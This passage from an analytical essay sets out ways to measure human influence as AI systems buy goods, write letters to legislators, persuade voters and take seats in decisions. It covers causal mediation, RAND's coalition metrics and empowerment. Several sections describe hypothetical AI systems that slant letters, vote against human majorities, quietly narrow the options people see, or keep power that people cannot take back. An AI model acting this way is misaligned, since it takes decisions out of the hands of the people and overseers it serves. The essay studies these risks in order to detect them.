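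The estimates in these studies describe the influence of purchasing power as much as of preferences. Ageing changed who the customers were and Medicare changed what they could afford, but none of the studies changed what people wanted. Suppose a million people with one disease can each spend $20 a year on a treatment, and 20,000 people with another can each spend $5,000. Over fifteen years, roughly the market life of a new drug, the first group would spend $300 million and the second $1.5 billion. Acemoglu and Linn cite a development cost of around $800 million, so a company would work on the second disease. Even if the million people came to want a treatment twice as much, they couldn't spend more, so their stronger preferences would have no effect.

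### Voting against cages, buying from them

In 2008, 63 per cent of California's voters supported a ban on small cages for laying hens. At the time, 90 to 95 per cent of the eggs Californians bought came from hens in such cages, according to Lusk's *Why Don't People Vote Like They Shop*. Economists call this the vote-buy gap. It has lasted, with NC State (2022) putting cage-free eggs at only 14 per cent of the state's egg consumption.

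Norwood (2012), in *The private provision of animal‐friendly eggs and pork*, suggests that the voters and the shoppers may have been different people, but this can't easily explain such a large gap because nearly all voters eat eggs (Bovay and Sumner, 2013). Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, removed any difference between the two groups by having the same people choose real snacks with real money and then vote in a laboratory.

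In *Why Don't We Vote Like We Shop*, Lusk calls the California vote an "unfunded mandate" because voters required farmers to use costlier methods that shoppers had shown they wouldn't pay for. This treats purchases as the better guide to what people want, but the same preferences can produce both the vote and the purchases.

Californians eat about 300 eggs each a year, or 25 dozen. Bovay and Sumner cite a premium of about $1 a dozen for cage-free eggs, so switching costs each person about $25 a year. A hen lays roughly 300 eggs a year, so one person who switches gets about one hen out of a cage, while a law covering all 40 million Californians gets about 40 million hens out. Suppose someone would pay a ten-thousandth of a cent for each hen. Switching alone would cost that person $25 for a benefit they value at a ten-thousandth of a cent. The law would cost them the same $25 for a benefit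 they value at $40, so it makes sense for them to buy the cheaper caged eggs and vote for the ban.

Voters may not think this carefully. One vote almost never decides a referendum, so people can feel kind by voting yes with almost no effect on what they pay for eggs. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* describes a survey that made the cost harder to ignore. It asked residents of three states with cage-free laws how much they would need to save on eggs before they voted to lift the ban, though their answers were still hypothetical.

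Whether an outcome counts as congruent with people's preferences can depend on whether those preferences are measured by votes or by purchases. California's egg market in 2008 went against what the majority voted for, and a ban on cages would bring it into line. But if purchases are the measure, the market was already giving people what they wanted, and a ban would take that away. Purchases are a poor measure of preferences here because somebody bought every egg sold, so the market would look congruent almost whatever it offered. If the outcome is how many of the state's hens live in cages, the vote is the better measure, since people were voting on that outcome, whereas a purchase only shows what someone chose for their own kitchen at that day's prices.

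### When someone else does the shopping

Elasticities could easily fail to show a loss of household influence if firms or AI agents came to make more of the purchases. Suppose households buy all the eggs, and output falls by 0.8 of an egg for each egg they stop wanting. If they want 1 per cent fewer, output falls by 0.8 per cent. If firms instead buy 60 per cent of the eggs and households want 1 per cent fewer, total demand falls by only 0.4 per cent and output by 0.32 per cent. The effect per egg is still 0.8, so an analyst tracking that figure would not notice that households have lost three-fifths of their influence over total output.

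The effect per egg would also fall if the new buyers were more sensitive to price. If the firms' purchasing software stocked up whenever eggs got cheaper, with a demand elasticity of 2, the overall demand elasticity would rise from 0.5 to 1.4. Output would fall by 0.59 eggs for each egg that households stopped wanting, and the firms would buy most of the remaining 0.41.

People can still influence production when firms and machines do the buying. A bakery buys eggs because people want cakes, and an AI agent that orders a family's groceries may follow their wishes exactly. It could also give them finer control by finding farms that meet conditions no shopper has time to check. But suppose the agent also responds to suppliers' discounts, and orders only half an egg less for each egg the family stops wanting. If output falls by 0.8 eggs for each egg not ordered, the family's effect on output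 is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Researchers could estimate the 0.8 from sales records, but to find the 0.5 they would have to vary what families ask for and record what the agent buys.

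## Letters to legislators: influence that passes through people and through AI

Someone who wants a lower speed limit outside a school can ask a chatbot to write to their state legislator. The letter may then reflect that person's wishes, a bias in the chatbot, or a mixture of the two.

### Do legislators answer AI-written letters?

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. According to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, the emails covered six issues: guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Undergraduates wrote half the emails, and GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote the rest. Kreps and Kriner compared how often legislators replied to each group, assuming that a busy office wouldn't answer a clearly robotic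 message.

Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports virtually identical reply rates on gun control and health policy. On education, the AI letters got more replies, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On the other three issues, the reply rate for AI letters was about 2 percentage points lower on average.

This is an early result. Current models write far better than GPT-3, but offices may be more suspicious now than in 2020. Kreps and Kriner randomised who wrote each letter and measured replies rather than votes. They could therefore show that AI letters pass for human ones, but not how much either kind affects policy. Measuring that effect would require comparing legislators who got letters with legislators who got none.

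### Counting comments and summarising them

The number of letters can mislead even without AI. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, where Americans respond to proposed federal rules, could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on one proposal, where the count went from 310 to over a million by the next day. On another proposal, reporters cited 500,000 comments when the true figure was a little over 164,000.

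AI makes it easy to send many differently worded letters, which are harder to spot than copies of a single letter. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that apparently fake comments opposing renewable energy have inundated officials in some communities, though AI did not necessarily write them. In *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, Chen (2026) attributes a surge in complaints received by the American consumer finance regulator to ordinary people using AI. If that is right, many of the extra complaints express real grievances, but officials can't tell from the number of complaints who wrote them.

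Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* includes letters to elected officials among its 50 examples. When a letter took an evening to write, it showed that the sender cared about the issue. A letter that takes ten seconds with AI is weaker evidence, but people who have no free evenings or little confidence in their English can now write too.

Officials can use AI too. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the US government is experimenting with AI in rulemaking, and that former officials warn that courts could overturn the results. In an experiment, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) had 120 people act as legislators' staff and answer constituents' emails with AI suggestions. Those who got whole drafts mainly edited them. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch,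 and concludes that AI can increase constituents' trust by making replies more personal. But a legislator could send more personal replies without voting any differently.

Summaries could matter more than replies, because a legislator might read only the summary and not the letters. Suppose residents near the school are equally likely to want speed bumps, a crossing, a lower limit or no change. Identifying which they want takes 2 bits. If an AI summary reports only whether they want action, the legislator gets at most 0.81 bits about their wishes, even if the system sorts every letter correctly.

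### Dividing an effect between two routes

Suppose policy depends on letters that people write themselves, H, and letters that AI systems write for them, L. People's average preference is P, and A is the AI systems' own slant, which pushes all the letters the same way whatever their users want:

H = P

L = 0.6P + 0.8A

Policy = 0.2H + 0.5L

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives Policy = 0.5P + 0.4A. If people want one unit more, policy rises by 0.5 units, of which 0.2 comes through their own letters and 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6) through AI.

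*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) restates the general definitions of such quantities that Judea Pearl gave in 2001. The cause changes from x* to x, Y is the outcome, and M is a mediator, a variable through which the cause affects the outcome. M(x) is the value M would take if the cause were x.

- **Total effect:** E(Y | do(x)) − E(Y | do(x*)). Everything downstream responds.
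- **Controlled direct effect:** E(Y | do(x), do(m)) − E(Y | do(x*), do(m)). We hold the mediator at a chosen value, m.
- **Natural direct effect:** E(Y | do(x), M(x*)) − E(Y | do(x*)). The cause changes, but the mediator behaves as if it hadn't.
- **Natural indirect effect:** E(Y | do(x*), M(x)) − E(Y | do(x*)). The cause stays put, but the mediator behaves as if it had changed.

If AI letters are the mediator, the total effect in the example is 0.5, both direct effects are 0.2 and the indirect effect is 0.3. Either direct effect plus the indirect effect equals the total because the model is linear. If a council acted only when it received requests in both human and AI letters, a change in residents' wishes from "no" to "yes" would have a total effect of 1. But the natural direct and indirect effects would both be 0, because neither kind of letter is enough alone.

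A path-specific effect extends this to any set of routes. We let the change in the cause travel along the arrows in those routes and keep the old value on every other arrow.

Estimating natural effects from records usually requires accounting for the common causes of preferences and AI letters, of preferences and policy, and of AI letters and policy. Randomising people's preferences would remove the first two kinds of common cause, but not the third. For example, a fatal crash might prompt an advocacy group to generate thousands of letters and also persuade legislators directly. An analyst who overlooked the crash would overestimate the letters' effect on policy.

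Even if we could measure everything, we might not be able to isolate the effect that passes through AI. Suppose residents' preferences set the mood of a town meeting, and the mood affects both what people write themselves and what they ask AI to write. To separate the two routes, the same meeting would have to be angry for one group of letter writers and calm for the other. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl showed in 2005 that a variable like this mood, which they called a recanting witness, generally makes the path-specific effect impossible to estimate, even with experiments. A linear model avoids the problem by assuming that each arrow has a constant effect, so we can multiply the effects along the route.

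### Direct and indirect effects in bits

Schamberg and colleagues also define these effects with information theory. Their specific total effect is the relative entropy between the outcomes when we set the cause to x and the outcomes when the cause varies as usual. Averaged over the cause's usual values, this equals information flow with nothing else fixed. For the direct effect, they compare outcomes under x with outcomes when the cause varies as usual but the mediator still responds to x. For the indirect effect, they compare outcomes under x with outcomes when the cause stays at x but the mediator varies as usual.

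Like other measures in bits, these don't show the direction of an effect. Suppose a council passes a bill if human and AI letters both favour it, rejects it if both oppose it, and tosses a coin if they disagree. Residents are equally likely to be for or against the bill. They write what they want, and the AI system always writes the opposite. The letters therefore always disagree, and the bill passes half the time, whatever residents want.

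With ordinary averages, a change from "against" to "for" has a direct effect of +0.5 and an indirect effect of −0.5, which cancel out. In bits, each effect is 0.21 and the total is 0. The values in bits show that both routes are active, but not that the AI is working against the residents.

### Influence through other decision-makers

An AI system or an official may act many times, each time reacting to what others have done. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies this with a simulated patient who has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round an AI system recommends a treatment, and a clinician can override it. After a bad outcome, we might find that a different recommendation would probably have saved the patient. But it might have done so only by changing what the clinician did, rather than because the treatment was better.

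To measure the part that passes through the clinician, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three imaginary worlds:

1. The AI makes the new recommendation, and we note what the clinician does from then on.
2. The AI makes the original recommendation, and we note what the AI does from then on.
3. The AI makes the original recommendation and then acts as in the second world, but the clinician acts as in the first.

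The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third world and the second. Path-specific effects compare only two worlds and can misstate this effect. If a clinician ignores the AI's recommendations and looks only at the patient, a new treatment could change the patient's condition and therefore what the clinician does next. A path-specific effect that blocks the treatment's own influence on the patient would still be zero. If we unblock that influence, the measure can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides the AI.

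The distinction mattered in their simulation, where they considered changes to the AI's recommendations that would have given a failed case more than an 80 per cent chance of success. Even when the clinician trusted the AI a good deal, close to 40 per cent of these changes also had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75.

In the letters example, the AI-specific effect is how much policy would change if people wrote their own letters as before, but the AI systems acted as though people wanted something else. For a single round, it equals the 0.3 we already have. Over several years, it would also include how the AI systems responded to new laws and to each other. Estimating it requires strong assumptions. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that each variable's possible values have a known order, and that random influences push the variable consistently along that order. Their estimates were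 much less accurate when they used the wrong order, and it is hard to say what the right order would be for a set of road plans.

### When AI also shapes preferences

So far, AI has affected only the letters. Suppose it also affects what people want:

P = 0.5A + U

U is what people contribute themselves. It is independent of A and has the same variance. Policy now becomes

Policy = 0.5 × (0.5A + U) + 0.4A = 0.65A + 0.5U

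Because the causes are independent, each one's share of the variance in policy is proportional to its squared coefficient. People's own contribution therefore accounts for 0.5² / (0.65² + 0.5²), or about 37 per cent, of the variance, and the AI's slant accounts for the other 63 per cent.

The average causal effect does not show this. If we intervene to set people's preferences, policy still changes by 0.5 for each unit of change in preferences, because the intervention replaces whatever had shaped them. Observational data are even more misleading, because preferences predict 81 per cent of the variance in policy when the AI influences both, much as presidents' speeches could influence both opinion and defence budgets.

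| | Effect of preferences on policy | People's own share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| AI letters have no slant, AI doesn't shape preferences | 0.5 | 100% |
| AI doesn't shape preferences, but its letters are slanted | 0.5 | 61% |
| AI shapes preferences, but adds no slant to letters | 0.5 | 80% |
| AI shapes preferences and its letters are slanted | 0.5 | 37% |

The last column is an example of intrinsic causal contribution, a measure from *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020). The paper explains it with three trains. If train A is late, train B waits for it, and train C waits for B. B's intrinsic contribution to C's delay is only the delay B adds to what it inherited from A. Under a standard intervention, we would instead ask what would have happened if B had left on time, which might have meant leaving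 A's passengers behind.

To calculate the measure, we rewrite the outcome in terms of what each variable adds by itself, as we did with A and U. We then ask how much our uncertainty about the outcome falls when we learn one of these additions:

contribution of U = uncertainty(Y | T) − uncertainty(Y | T, U)

T is the set of additions we already know. We can measure the uncertainty as variance or entropy. In the linear model, learning U removes the same amount of variance whether or not we already know A. In other models the order matters, so Janzing and colleagues average over every order, using a method from game theory called Shapley values. For the two towns that could each block the other's swimming pool, learning Easton's wish removes no uncertainty if we learn it first and 1 bit if we learn it second. Each town's contribution is therefore half a bit, and the two add up to the full bit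 of uncertainty about the pool.

They also describe a matching intervention, called structure-preserving, that leaves the AI's influence on people in place and randomly redraws only the part that people add. Causal strength, the measure based on cutting arrows, ignores by design where a cause got its value, so it can't make this distinction.

Intrinsic contribution has a weakness: it depends on how far back we trace the causes. If half the variance in U came from the local newspaper, adding the newspaper to the graph would cut people's share from 37 to about 19 per cent, although the AI would be no more powerful than before. Adding schools and parents as well might leave people with only a small share. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing the same population before and after a change in AI use, with the same list of causes both times, than for measuring how much of anyone's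 opinion is their own.

### How much do chatbots change political views?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 British adults, on how much AI can change people's preferences. Nineteen models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Under typical conditions, a conversation raised people's agreement with the position argued for by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise it by an estimated 15.9 points. A month after conversations with one of the models, GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

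The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. One version of GPT-4o was more persuasive when instructed to use more information, but only 62 per cent of its claims were then accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

*AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science* (Rand, 2025) introduces experiments in which chatbots also affected people's views of candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, the effect was much larger than that of typical political advertising, and about a third of it remained more than a month later. But participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

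AI can now out-persuade skilled people in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI moved people's views by about 13 points, elite debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and members of the public by 4.7. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. In another test, AI got people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than the canvassers did, so the effect extends beyond survey answers.

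But most of the change in views faded. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Researchers had paid people to have these conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. Some of the 3,160 participants spent eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted their attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because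 chatbots can't make people sit through a debate.

Kalla's result is the best guide to everyday use, and it suggests that the model's 0.5 is far too high for now. If we replace it with 0.034, people's own share of the variance in policy is 59 per cent, close to the 61 per cent with no persuasion. With 0.36, their share is 43 per cent. Applying Kalla's result to the model this way is only approximate, because the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so its effects on the national average would partly cancel out. A chatbot with one slant would push everyone the same way, and even a 1-point shift could decide a close election.

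Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence yet that AI persuasion works outside studies. That fits Kalla's result, though shifts of a point or so would be hard to notice. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that some campaigns use AI texting to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them.

An AI's slant can also depend on the user. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test in which 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same questions with its memory of earlier conversations on and off. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The effect is small and the analysis preliminary, but it means A may partly depend on P. Some of what looks like the AI's slant would then be the AI repeating people's own views to them, perhaps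 a little more strongly.

### Is influence through AI lost influence?

In the original model, the effect of people's preferences on policy is 0.5. Three-fifths of that effect passes through AI, and it should still count as people's influence. Without AI letters, the effect would be only 0.2, from the letters people write themselves. A faithful assistant could extend people's influence by writing for those who would otherwise not have written.

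People can gain from a slanted assistant if someone else had most of the influence before. Suppose lobbyists also affect policy, with a coefficient of 0.5 and the same variance as the other causes. Without AI, people's own contribution accounts for 14 per cent of the variance in policy and lobbying for the other 86 per cent. With AI that slants the letters and shapes preferences as strongly as in the worst case above, people's share rises to 27 per cent. The AI's share is larger, at 46 per cent, but only lobbying's share falls, to 27 per cent.

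That gain depends on officials continuing to trust their mail. If they can't tell whether a real constituent is behind a letter, they may reasonably give less weight to all letters, including those people write themselves. In the model, if officials cut the weight of all mail by more than 60 per cent, people's preferences would have less effect than before AI arrived.

AI can also take part without adding a slant. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested ways to rephrase messages in heated political conversations. The conversation partners of people who used it rated the conversations more highly, and the suggestions did not change people's policy positions. *Generative AI voting*, which simulates AI representatives that vote on people's behalf, finds that fair voting methods can withstand biases in the models, so the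 effect of a slant also depends on how a town combines the votes.

Persuasion is harder to judge, since people may change their minds for good reasons. To help separate good influence from bad, *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares the opinion changes that chatbots cause with those in Deliberative Polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue in depth. This is more informative than the size of the change alone, but it assumes that poll participants changed their minds for good reasons. We also can't rely on people's sense of having learned something. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people felt they had learned as much from them.

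If 10,000 people write their own letters and make independent mistakes in expressing what they want, the mistakes mostly cancel out, and the error in the average is a hundredth of a typical person's. If they all use the same AI model, its slant doesn't cancel out, and the developer could change that slant overnight with an update.

Researchers can check for this without changing anyone's real preferences. They could give several AI models the same instructions and compare the slant of their letters. As with the agent that buys groceries, they could also vary the instructions to one model and see how closely its letters follow them.

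## RAND's coalition model: measuring human influence where AI takes part in decisions

AI wrote the letters about the speed limit, but people still voted on the law. AI can also take part in a decision, or replace the people who used to make it. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an IT official at the US Agriculture Department who thinks the department can no longer afford to keep a person involved.

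Moon and Boudreaux, who work at the American research organisation RAND, built their model to track changes like this. They describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. Organisations can remove people from decision-making roles, AI systems can gain decision-making power alongside people, or AI systems can control which options people see.

### Who can settle a decision

The model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decision-making. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a decision by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

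Suppose a board of five decides by majority vote. Any three members can settle a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems take over some of the seats, the ten coalitions change as follows:

| Board | Three humans | Two humans, one AI | One human, two AIs | Three AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four humans, one AI | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Three humans, two AIs | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
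| Two humans, three AIs | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Only the composition changes. Each minimal coalition still has three members, and each board member still belongs to six of the ten. The other two metrics change if an AI gets more than one vote. Suppose an AI with three votes joins four people with one vote each. Four of the seven votes are enough, so the minimal coalitions are the AI with any one person, and all four people. The smallest coalition now has two members, and the AI belongs to four of the five minimal coalitions.

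The composition of minimal coalitions can stay entirely human while the number of people deciding falls. If the board shrinks from five humans to three, its minimal coalitions are three pairs of humans. Moon and Boudreaux would count this as human disenfranchisement, and it shows up in the drop in coalition size from three to two.

The share of minimal coalitions that are all human can also exaggerate a change. On a board of 19 people and two AIs, only 21 per cent of minimal coalitions are all human, although the people could easily outvote the AIs. The average share of humans in a minimal coalition is 90 per cent, which better reflects how the votes are divided.

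### When the AIs vote with the humans

Composition depends on who has a vote, not on how they use it. Take the board of three humans and two AIs, and suppose each human is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. The AIs could behave in at least four ways:

| How the two AIs vote | Human majority gets its way | Average causal effect of one human's vote | Information about human votes in the result (bits) |
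|---|---|---|---|
| With the human majority | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| By separate coin tosses | 81% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Together, by one coin toss | 63% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Against the human majority | 25% | 0 | 1.00 |

All four rows have the same ten minimal coalitions. In the first row, the humans' votes determine the result exactly as they would if the AIs weren't there. The AIs' votes are just another path for human influence, which a path-specific effect would measure. In the last row, the humans' votes still determine the result, so the information is a full bit, but two humans who agree always lose if the third disagrees.

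Moon and Boudreaux count AI enfranchisement as a loss of human agency because it changes who belongs to the decisive groups. By that measure, the first row is as bad as the last. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) similarly argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI can reduce human agency even when it does what people intend.

This is too harsh as a measure of present influence, but unlike sensitivity, it shows whether people are guaranteed to win when they agree. The one all-human coalition guarantees that if all three humans agree, they win in every row of the table, whatever the AIs do. On a board of two humans and three AIs, people have no such guarantee, even if the AIs have sided with them in every vote so far. A software update could change how the AIs vote overnight, and people could have seen that risk beforehand only from the composition of the coalitions.

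We could instead define coalitions by what people can achieve given how the AIs currently behave. If the AIs always follow the human majority, any two humans can settle a decision, so the three minimal coalitions are all pairs of humans. Analysts using the metrics should therefore state which definition they use.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human participation in high-stakes decisions. On the same board, suppose a proposal needs a majority that includes at least two humans. If the AIs always vote against the human majority, the rule raises how often that majority gets its way from 25 to 63 per cent. The whole improvement comes from a stronger veto over proposals that most of the humans oppose. The rule doesn't help them pass proposals, because the AIs can still defeat one that two humans want and the third doesn't.

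### When AI writes the options

Now suppose all five board members are human and an AI drafts the options for a road budget. The members always agree, and they are equally likely to want any whole number of millions from $1 million to $8 million. If the AI doesn't offer the budget they want, they choose the closest one on offer.

| What the AI offers | Information about the board's wish (bits) | Average gap from the wish ($ million) |
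|---|---|---|
| All eight budgets | 3.00 | 0 |
| $3 million and $6 million | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| $7 million and $8 million | 0.54 | 2.6 |
| The budget the board wants and one other | 3.00 | 0 |

By the voting rules alone, every row has ten minimal coalitions of three humans. Yet with the third menu, the board spends $7 million under seven of its eight possible wishes. The AI has the same kind of power as the superintendents who wrote Oregon's school budgets, but it doesn't have to use that power against the board. In the last row, it shortens the menu without reducing the board's control.

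Moon and Boudreaux deal with this by treating agenda control as a separate route, and they recommend testing whether AI systems shape which alternatives reach human decision-makers. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes and "practically invisible", because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out.

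The coalition metrics can reveal agenda control if we apply them to each possible outcome instead of each vote. If only $7 million and $8 million are on offer, no group of humans can secure a $4 million budget on their own. That takes three humans and the AI, so every minimal coalition for $4 million includes the AI. But researchers can only calculate this if they know that $4 million was possible. They could ask people to list options before seeing the AI's draft, then check which of those options the draft leaves out.

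A larger problem for measuring a population's influence is that coalition members may not represent anyone else. Five generals who rule by majority vote have ten minimal coalitions, all human, but the public may have no influence over them. A single official who faithfully follows opinion polls could give residents a lot of influence but would score badly on coalition size. The metrics can cover the public if the model includes the elections that choose the board, but someone would still have to measure how closely board members follow their voters.

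### The end state

The end state in the RAND model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. An AI that decides everything alone would fit this description, but so would a human dictator, or a board of five people that acts only when all five agree, since the whole board is then the only minimal coalition. Every member of that board has a veto, so there is little or no loss of human agency. The number of minimal coalitions is therefore a poor measure of human agency without their size and composition.

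The definition also leaves open whether the end state is reversible. Boudreaux says people might not recover from it because AIs in control would have to choose to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to take over, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be expensive and complicated.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model the loss of skills with equations in which people's capability and the amount of work they delegate affect each other. They assume that learning requires both existing capability and practice, and that people forget what they don't use. They calibrated the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, and found a critical threshold for the loss of human capability. A town clerk who no longer knows how to draw up a budget can't make much use of the legal right to reject the AI's version.

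*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the level of human influence at a given time from the probability of losing it permanently. Suppose a town lets an AI set its budget for one year, under a law that then expires. Human influence over that year's budget would be low, but the risk of permanent loss might be low too. If the town instead renewed the arrangement every year and dismissed its finance staff, human influence over each budget would be the same, but the risk would be much higher. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping enough people with the necessary expertise.

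### Empowerment and POWER

Two other formal measures start from what an agent can do rather than from who has a vote. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what its sensors detect later. If nothing the agent does makes a difference, its empowerment is zero. If it can reliably bring about any of eight states, its empowerment is 3 bits. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes empowerment as the maximal potential causal flow from actions to sensors, which is the information flow when actions are chosen to make it as large as possible. The same work cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

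On the board with two AIs, the three humans together have 1 bit of empowerment in all four rows of the earlier table, because they can always settle the result by voting together. On a board with two humans and three AIs, the humans together have 0.46 bits if each AI votes by a separate coin toss, and none if the AIs vote as a bloc and ignore the humans.

A group's empowerment isn't the sum of its members' empowerment. On a board of five humans, each member has about 0.1 bits if the others vote at random, but together they have 1 bit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the formula for a single agent doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents.

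*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines POWER, which measures an agent's average ability to achieve varied goals. We calculate it by averaging how well the agent could do, if it acted perfectly, over many randomly drawn goals. Suppose each goal is to get a particular one of eight road plans, each goal is equally likely, and achieving it is worth 1. Someone who can choose any plan has an average of 1. If an AI offers only two of the plans, the average falls to 0.25, while empowerment falls from 3 bits to 1 bit.

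Unlike empowerment, POWER takes account of how much the outcomes matter. If people cared about one of those two plans 90 per cent of the time, their average would be at least 0.9, but their empowerment would still be 1 bit. Choosing among sixteen paint colours for a data centre would add little POWER for people whose goals are mostly about its size. But someone has to decide which goals to include and how much weight to give each, as with the lists of wishes for causal specificity.

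Empowerment and POWER are both open to the remote-control objection from the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*. Suppose a remote has eight unlabelled buttons, each of which makes the council adopt a different road plan. Its owner has 3 bits of empowerment, because the buttons control the outcome. The owner's POWER is also at its maximum, because the calculation assumes they act perfectly. But an owner who presses buttons at random gets the plan they want one time in eight, and their wishes provide 0 bits of information about the result.

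We can avoid the problem by measuring the effect of what people want instead of what they do. If we intervene on people's wishes and let them act on whatever they know, the result also reflects what they don't know. Labeling the buttons would raise the information from 0 bits to 3 without changing the council or the remote.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) takes a step towards this by comparing empowerment with uncertainty about a person's goal. It considers a person who acts alongside a robot and can see what happens after each step. With two possible actions per step, the person has at most 3 bits of empowerment after three steps, which is just enough to single out one of eight goals. Still, the calculation scores what the person could do without predicting their actual choices.

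### What 1.5 million conversations show

These measures describe potential control, which people may fail to use well even in their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

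They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their values. In one of their examples, someone who wants to protect a forest asks an AI to draft a public comment. If the draft doesn't express that position and the person submits it anyway, the action doesn't match the person's values.

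Someone's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They analysed conversations from one week in December 2025 using software that protected users' privacy. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The filter kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential or related warning signs.

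About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, the most common of the three severe forms. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

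The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm, such as users who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that the AI had written. They found distortion of beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actions in 0.018 per cent. These figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets following advice may never tell the chatbot.

Separate data from users who gave feedback suggest that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This is weaker evidence than the random sample, because the kinds of users who give feedback may have changed.

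Sharma and colleagues studied individuals because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. Their definition also deliberately leaves out whether the world matches a person's values. Under this definition, someone who understands the road budget, knows what they want and writes to the council is not disempowered, even if the council throws every letter away. The definition could therefore count nobody in a population as disempowered even if that population had no influence over its laws.

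The rates also don't show whether the distortions all push public opinion the same way or mostly cancel out, as independent mistakes in people's letters would. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if what the teams produced reflected human values less well.

### Indicators to track

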